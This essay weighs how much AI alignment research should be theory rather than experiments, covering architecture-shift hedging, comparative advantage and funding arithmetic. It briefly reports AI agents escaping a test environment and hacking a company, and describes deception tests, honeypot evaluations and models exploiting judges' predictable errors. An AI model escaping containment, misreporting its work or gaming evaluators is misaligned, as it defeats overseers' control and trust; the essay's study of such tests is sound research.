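Theory's share changes less than you might expect from these numbers. The calculation in the table starts with weights of 0.024 for theory and 1 for empirical work, which give theory its present share of 2.3%, and multiplies each weight by the expected value above.

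| Chance of a shift | Advantage if s = 0.9, e = 0.1 | Theory's share | Advantage if s = 0.5, e = 0.3 | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 2.5% | 0.02 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 0.24 | 3.1% | 0.06 | 2.5% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 4.7% | 0.12 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.72 | 10.3% | 0.18 | 3.4% |

At a 30% chance of a change of architecture, the two people's answers differ by about four theorists in a field of 620. The hedge justifies a much larger share for theory only if someone thinks a change is very likely and expects it to make most experiments worthless. Anyone whose estimate of theory's weight already allows for a new architecture would be counting it twice by adding it here.

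A shift might help theory more by giving it time, because if language models stall, someone has to invent their replacement. Suppose theory has a 10% chance of having enough time without a shift and a 60% chance with one, and take p = 0.3, s = 0.5 and e = 0.3. Theory's share is then 2.0%, compared with 1.1% if a shift brought no extra time.

### Byrnes's case for brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, puts p very high. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. His main evidence is the human cortex, which is more or less uniform and consists of about 100 million repeating units. People used it to invent farming, science and computers, which have little to do with the tasks their ancestors faced on the African savannah. He infers that the cortex runs a fairly simple, general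 learning algorithm that nobody understands yet, and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar.

Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, so he expects existing human knowledge to limit them. He points out that no AI can yet found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He says he could be wrong, and he wants other people to prepare for superintelligent language models.

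Byrnes also expects very little warning. He estimates that the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. Alignment researchers would then have to prepare while it still looked unimpressive. If the change were slower, experimenters could switch to the new systems when they appeared, so there would be less need to hedge with theory in advance, even if Byrnes is right about language models.

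*My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a more modest argument that doesn't depend on language models failing. Nobody yet knows what algorithm AGI will use, so different researchers should plan for different possibilities. Byrnes thinks work on the brain-like case has far fewer resources than work on the language-model case, and head-counts of the field support this.

Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them would agree, if asked, that the algorithms might change, but he finds that they answer every other question about the future as if they won't. If he is right, the field may be planning around a lower p than its members would state.

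### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also expects a change. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models". These systems learn from cameras and other sensors, predict the results of possible actions and choose the best one. He says language models are useful for writing code but are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

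He has sometimes been less categorical. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that at a conference in June he conceded that better language models could be one path, although "kind of a slow way". Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was again presenting them as a dead end the next month. p is close to 1 if language models are a dead end, but if they are only slow, it depends on whether world models overtake them. LeCun doesn't expect his own approach to produce anything like human-level intelligence next year.

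LeCun's expertise makes his doubts worth taking seriously, though he has also staked a company on them. But someone could accept everything he says about architecture and still see no reason to hire an alignment theorist. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun isn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity. He blames bad system design for the incident in July when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

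### The record of language models in 2026

Recent progress is evidence against a low ceiling for language models. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at twice its historical rate, which doesn't look like a plateau. At the end of 2025 Byrnes joked that the plateau would come "any day now", but conceded that there had been none so far.

To explain how a simple learning algorithm could stay undiscovered despite huge rewards for finding it, Byrnes compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. That comparison now looks weaker, because Zvi reports that Claude and a mathematician have proved the hypothesis. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be much harder to believe that imitating people keeps language models close to what people already know, though it won't follow that a language model could run a company. A confirmed proof would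 also make it more likely that language models help to invent their replacement, whereas Byrnes expects them to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a programming library.

Many researchers expect the replacement to arrive gradually. Developers could give language models long-term memory, let them keep learning after training, improve their planning, and later remove some of the older parts. A new learning algorithm might also start out weak and work best when combined with a language model. The resulting AI would inherit a lot from today's models, and there might be no clear moment when the architecture changed. This seems more likely than a sudden replacement, given how much companies have already built around language models, but Byrnes's scenario is hard to rule out because he predicts almost no advance signs of it.

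The gradual view also shows that p means little until someone defines a shift. A person who counts the addition of long-term memory could reasonably set p at 0.9, but should expect most experiments to keep their value. With s = 0.9 and e = 0.8, the advantage is 0.09. Another person might count only a completely new learning algorithm, and set p at 0.15 and e at 0.1. With the same s, the advantage is 0.12. The two have almost equally strong reasons to fund theory, even though they seem to disagree strongly about the future of AI.

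### Would theory keep its value?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents is a good test of s. It assumes nothing about how its two idealised agents work internally, so no change of architecture could make it false.

The theorem would still be correct after a change of architecture, but its value depends on whether it applies to real systems. It requires identical predictions, which a person and an AI rarely make, and the AI's concepts might not satisfy mediation and redundancy even approximately. A brain-like AI that learned from its own experience could differ from people more than a language model trained on their writing does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the theorem's assumptions fit the new AI well. If the theorem keeps 0.9 of its value when they fit and 0.1 when they don't, s is 0.5.

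A high s can also be misleading, because s only compares theory's value after a shift with its value before. If the idealisation fits neither language models nor their successors, the theory has no practical value to begin with, so a shift can't reduce it.

Theory might instead become more valuable after a shift. LeCun proposes a system that predicts the results of its actions and picks the best action. Such a system is closer than a chatbot to the agents studied in agent foundations. Byrnes similarly expects brain-like AI to be a kind of reinforcement-learning agent with an explicit reward function. If either is right, s could be greater than 1. With s = 1.2, e = 0.3 and p = 0.3, theory's advantage is 0.27, more than four times what it would be with s = 0.5.

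The shift to deep learning is a reason not to assume that theory is a good hedge against a change of architecture. Open Philanthropy's advisers expected the shift to make MIRI's agenda less useful. Some of MIRI's ideas still shape how people talk about AI agents, but developers don't use its theorems to align language models. In this case the concepts survived better than the formal results, so 0.9 looks too high for s.

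### Would experiments keep theirs?

Testing for deception is an empirical method that could still work after a change of architecture. A researcher gives an AI a task on which it would score better by misreporting what it did, then compares its report with a record of its actions. The researcher can repeat the test after telling the AI that nobody is checking. The method requires only that the AI can attempt the task and report on it, whatever its internal design.

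The findings are less likely than the method to apply to a new architecture. If one language model lies in 5% of such tests, we would still know little about how often a brain-like AI would lie. Even the method could become less reliable. A question that predicts dishonesty in language models might not predict it in other systems, and a more capable AI might recognise that it was being tested. Byrnes adds that a brain-like AI would keep learning after the test, so it could later work out how to do something it had failed to do before. Some tests for deception also depend on reading the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, so they would fail on an AI that doesn't reason in words.

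This suggests a rough way to estimate e. If 60% of the value of today's experiments lies in findings that would keep a tenth of their value, and 40% lies in methods that would keep six tenths, e is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3. For e to be 0.1, almost all the methods would have to fail too, which is hard to believe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, survived a larger change. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers showed in 2017 that it could be used to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and it later became a standard way to train chatbots.

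Experiments could also keep some value indirectly. If trustworthy language models help build and monitor their successors, the research that made them trustworthy will still matter, even if none of its findings apply to the successors. But the same models could also make the successors arrive sooner, which would offset part of this benefit.

The two survival rates may also be linked. Wentworth's programme is partly a bet that different minds tend to form the same concepts. If they do, theory about those concepts should apply to a new kind of AI, so s would be high. But researchers might then also be able to translate the new AI's internal states into those of a language model they already understand, which would make e high too. Shared concepts would then make the theory more durable but reduce its advantage over experiments.

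### Experiments on other kinds of AI

Experiments on systems other than language models are an alternative to theory as a hedge against a change of architecture. Few people in alignment seem to run such experiments, and in their survey, O'Brien and colleagues received too few ratings of these research areas to rank them.

Reinforcement-learning agents are an obvious choice for experiments. Byrnes thinks that aligning brain-like AI has somewhat more in common with aligning the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with aligning language models. He imagines future developers who have a place in their code for a reward function and don't know what to put there. A researcher could already test candidate reward functions on small agents, then put the agents in unfamiliar situations and see what they pursue. That would give quick feedback, which long-shot theory often lacks.

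The results might not hold for more capable agents. When today's agents behave badly, developers can switch them off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to fail catastrophically once agents become capable enough. Soares has much the same worry about experiments on language models, so changing the type of AI doesn't avoid the problem.

These experiments also require a guess about what will replace language models. Suppose there are four equally likely replacements, and an experiment on one of them is worth 0.9 if that one arrives and 0.2 if another does. Its average value after a shift is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 for theory under the more cautious assumptions above. But for someone who is 70% sure of the right replacement, the average is 0.69, so they should prefer the experiment. Theory is therefore a better hedge for people who expect a shift but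 have no idea what comes next than for people like LeCun, who have a specific candidate.

Theory can also depend on one architecture, as Byrnes's research does. He spent 2025 on two plans for brain-like AI, one that would shape its desires directly and another that would give it a reward function based on human social instincts. He thinks both have severe problems. If he solved them and developers then built something unlike a brain, much of his solution might be useless.

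Experiments on alternative architectures carry an extra danger, because they could help someone build the AI they are meant to make safe. Byrnes complains that nearly everyone he knows of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful already presents the work as good for safety, and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it. A funder of such experiments would have to check whether each project teaches people more about controlling the new systems than about building them. General theory usually needs less of this scrutiny, which is a reason to prefer it when the two look about equally valuable as hedges.

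## Who is best placed to do theory?

Even if everyone agreed on how much alignment research should be theory, they would still have to decide who should do it. The usual answer is based on comparative advantage, which means that theory should go to the people who give up least by doing it, even if others would do it better.

Suppose an AI company and a university each have ten alignment researchers (the figures are invented). In a year, a company researcher could produce either 10 units of useful experiments or 2 units of theory, and a university researcher could produce 1 unit of either. The company is better at both, but it gives up 5 units of experiments for each unit of theory, while the university gives up only 1.

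If the field needs 10 units of theory, the university can supply them all while the company produces 100 units of experiments. If five company researchers did the theory instead, everyone else together would produce only 60 units of experiments. So the best plan has everyone at the university doing theory and everyone at the company doing experiments, which puts half of the 20 researchers on theory.

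### OpenAI's case for outside research

OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that companies like it are uniquely placed to do research that needs a lot of computing power and access to frontier models, the most capable models of the day, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It wants independent teams to test different assumptions and explore conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organization's plans.

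OpenAI also makes a version of the hedging argument. It says that progress towards AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem itself, and that today's main methods may not scale as expected. If so, it thinks foundational work by outsiders would be especially important, provided that work was "uncorrelated" with the companies' own.

The grant is weaker evidence of support for theory than these statements. OpenAI did not influence the choice of projects or require that any be theoretical. Its money let UK AISI fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. At the average award of £450,000, it would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. OpenAI doesn't propose a share for theory. It also has an interest in this division of labour, which leaves its own staff free to do research that is useful to its products.

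Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic takes a similar view in an interview with Wiblin. He thinks some ways of reducing AI risk are open only to a competitive frontier company, but that outside groups have their own advantages and can do as much good. His wife co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't neutral either.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind want from outsiders

Anthropic has mostly encouraged outsiders to run experiments. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, by members of its alignment team, describes open problems they considered important. The problems cover roughly 15 topics, including how to measure a model's alignment, monitor its internal activity and make it forget dangerous information. The team explicitly invites theorists to work on only one topic, the failures that can arise when many AI agents interact, which it considers "ripe for theory-driven approaches"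 from game theory, as well as for experiments.

OpenAI was explaining what outsiders could do better than a company, whereas Anthropic was suggesting research that people could do now and that developers would find useful later. Anthropic included many topics simply because it lacked the capacity to work on them itself. Someone who believes that outsiders should spend ten years on a theory of agency could still leave it off Anthropic's list. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu", so the absence of agent foundations is only weak evidence of what its researchers think of the subject.

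Some of the experimental topics could suit a mathematician too. One concerns a reward signal with systematic errors, such as the approval of human judges who make predictable mistakes. A capable model might learn to predict these errors and give answers that look right to the judges but are wrong. Anthropic suggests building testbeds in which researchers know the correct reward, but the problem is precise enough that a theorist could also try to prove when such errors would be harmless.

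In a 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team listed its advantages as frontier models, information about how they were made, and plenty of computing power. The team said it also often has project ideas that gain little from being done inside a company, so "it can just be better to do them externally". It encourages interested staff to advise outside researchers. The team didn't say how many of these project ideas are theoretical.

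The team agrees with many theorists that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to dangerous ones, so it chooses projects largely through conceptual arguments about future AI. But it usually targets AI at a roughly human level, and its example projects include debate and honeypot evaluations, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems unlikely to be caught.

In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says the team he leads often looks between three months and five years ahead. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the team now concentrates more on getting its methods into production. A planning horizon this short leaves little room for a theory that needs ten years, even if the field as a whole would benefit from it.

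### A theorist who has worked in both places

*Theory and AI Alignment* draws on Scott Aaronson's experience at both a company and a university. He is a theoretical computer scientist who spent most of his career on quantum computing, then took two years' leave to work on alignment at OpenAI. He now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a theory group at the University of Texas at Austin.

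At OpenAI, Aaronson worked out a way to watermark text from a language model. A model chooses each word partly at random, using probabilities it calculates. His method replaces some of the randomness with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. The probabilities don't change, so the text is as good as before, but someone with the key can detect a statistical pattern in it.

OpenAI never used the watermarking method, partly because it worried that customers would hate watermarks and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind has put something very similar into its Gemini models. A company can therefore employ a theorist, get a practical result quickly and still reject it for commercial reasons. Theorists outside the companies can choose their problems more freely, but they still need a company to adopt their solutions.

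Aaronson's work in Texas shows that theory can need very little equipment. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, studied which random neural networks are suitable for testing the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture. For networks that are far wider than they are deep, suitability depends on the activation function, the simple rule each artificial neuron applies to its input. The outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when this function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common activation function, doesn't meet this condition, but subtracting the right constant from it makes it do so.

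Universities may still need help finding problems worth solving. Aaronson describes progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical" and says that after a few years he has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute. He is recruiting people to his group and asking alignment researchers to send it problems. The no-coincidence conjecture came from Christiano when he was at the Alignment Research Center. If a funder paid only for more mathematicians, too few people might be formulating questions for them.

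### Could theorists switch to experiments?

Comparative advantage is a weak reason to stay in theory if theorists could do experiments almost as well. Suppose a theorist has ten years before powerful AI arrives, needs one year to retrain, and would then be 80% as productive as a typical experimenter (these figures are also invented). Switching would produce as much as a typical experimenter does in 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 years. The theorist should therefore stay in theory if a year of their theory is worth at least 0.72 years of a typical experimenter's work. If they would be only 30% as productive after retraining, the threshold falls to 0.27.

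Short timelines make retraining less attractive because it takes up more of the time left. With three years instead of ten, the theorist who would be 80% as productive after a year of retraining gets the equivalent of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 years of experiments out of three, so the threshold is 0.53 instead of 0.72. But short timelines also reduce the value of theory, so the theorist may still do best to switch.

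In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews, the training programme MATS distinguished "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results, from "Connectors", who use theoretical ideas to find new directions. Its rough estimate was that a recruit from outside AI safety might need six months or more of training to become a useful Iterator. It considered Connectors nearly impossible to hire from outside, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it.

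If MATS is right, the field could turn a theorist into an experimenter much faster than it could replace the theorist, which is a reason to keep a few more theorists than their current results seem to justify. But Connectors aren't the same as long-shot theorists. MATS's examples include Shlegeris as well as Christiano, and it says most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves.

AI coding tools may have made switching easier. Google DeepMind still wants its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, but it mostly cares how productive they are with AI coding agents. It allows these agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most candidates who refuse them to fail. But MATS Research heard in 23 interviews in late 2025 that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code. A mathematician who has never maintained a large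 program would probably have the same trouble.

Theorists could also leave to join AI companies, although nobody seems to have counted how many do. Joining a company doesn't always mean giving up theory. When OpenAI recruited Aaronson, it wanted to know whether famous theorems about computation could help with debate between AI systems. Most research jobs at these companies require strong software skills, so the companies can't hire many pure mathematicians. Their hiring probably has more effect on people who could do either theory or software-heavy research, and on students deciding what to learn.

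### Which skills employers want

In 2024 most organizations wanted to hire Iterators. Few wanted Connectors, although many aspiring Connectors were applying to training programmes. Small research groups had especially little use for them, because a Connector had usually founded the group to pursue a particular idea and needed people to test it. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

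Universities valued Connectors more than companies did. Academics especially liked research that linked today's language models to older work on AI, because they treated the transformer, the design behind those models, as one of several approaches worth studying. That makes universities a natural place for work meant to stay useful if another design replaces the transformer.

Independent researchers have no product schedule to meet, but they do have to persuade funders, which limits their freedom. Their funders told MATS that they preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new agendas.

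MATS Research found that employers still strongly preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organizations it interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. This forecast is plausible, but it is based on impressions from interviews, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 report held up. A commenter worried that people might prepare for Connector jobs that never appeared.

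The companies, at least, showed little sign of the change by June 2026. In an interview with Wiblin, Shah described growing demand for software engineers relative to machine-learning researchers, although he thought conceptual ability still mattered.

Employers' preferences are a poor measure of theory's value, because a company with a backlog of experiments will want people to run them. The reports are better evidence of how quickly the field can grow. MATS Research found a serious shortage of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, and long-shot theory has only a few dozen people. If ten of them could each supervise two newcomers, the field could train only 20 new theorists at a time, however much money funders offered.

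### AE Studio's choice

An organization can also choose research that others have neglected. AE Studio, the company behind the 2024 survey of alignment researchers, is a technology consultancy that reinvests profits from client work in alignment research. This income gives it some independence from grant-makers. Its website argues that talent and money are concentrated on "a handful of consensus agendas", and that it should therefore take many "shots on goal".

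The strength of this argument depends on whether the shots would fail for the same reasons. If 20 approaches each had a 3% chance of success and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. But if all 20 relied on the same doubtful assumption about future AI, they might all fail together, and the chance of any success could be close to 3%. (The 20 and the 3% are invented.)

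AE Studio's comparative advantage is in engineering, so its neglected projects are mostly not long-shot theory. In *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, Arb Research estimates that about 15 full-time equivalents work on the programme and classifies it as engineering. The company looks for overlooked ideas it can test and works with theorists who could use engineers. Such collaboration might help theory more than hiring another theorist would, since a theorist who can't program could find out sooner whether an idea works.

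### People, money and the next grant

Because theorists are cheaper, a funder also has to decide whether its target for theory is a share of the people or of the money. In an invented field of 100 researchers, suppose a theorist costs $150,000 a year and an empirical researcher costs $500,000, including computing:

| | People | Total cost | Share of people | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
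| Theory | 10 | $1.5 million | 10% | 3.2% |
| Empirical work | 90 | $45 million | 90% | 96.8% |

If theory got 10% of the money instead, the same $46.5 million would pay for 31 theorists and about 84 empirical researchers, so 27% of the people would be theorists.

Theory's low cost is an advantage for a funder whose only limit is money. An empirical researcher costs more than three times as much as a theorist, so theory could be the better purchase even if each theorist achieved only a third as much. At these prices, a grant the size of OpenAI's $7.5 million would pay for 50 years of a theorist's work or 15 years of an empirical researcher's.

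Employers with a fixed number of posts don't have this advantage. MATS Research found that some large organizations could have taken on more people but had to wait for permission to add posts. For them, hiring a theorist means hiring one fewer empirical researcher, whatever each costs. A company and a foundation could therefore agree about the value of theory and still be right to devote different shares of their research to it.

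The share of its budget that a funder gives to theory should also depend on what other funders do. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, and a funder who controls $10 million of it wants theory to receive 5% of the total. If 3% of the other $90 million goes to theory, theory already receives $2.7 million. The funder would need to add $2.3 million, which is 23% of its own budget.

Two such funders, both wanting theory to get 5% of the field's money, could easily overshoot if neither knew the other's plans. Each would give $2.3 million, expecting the other to give only $300,000, or 3% of its budget. With another $2.4 million from the remaining $80 million, theory would receive $7 million, or 7% of the field's money.
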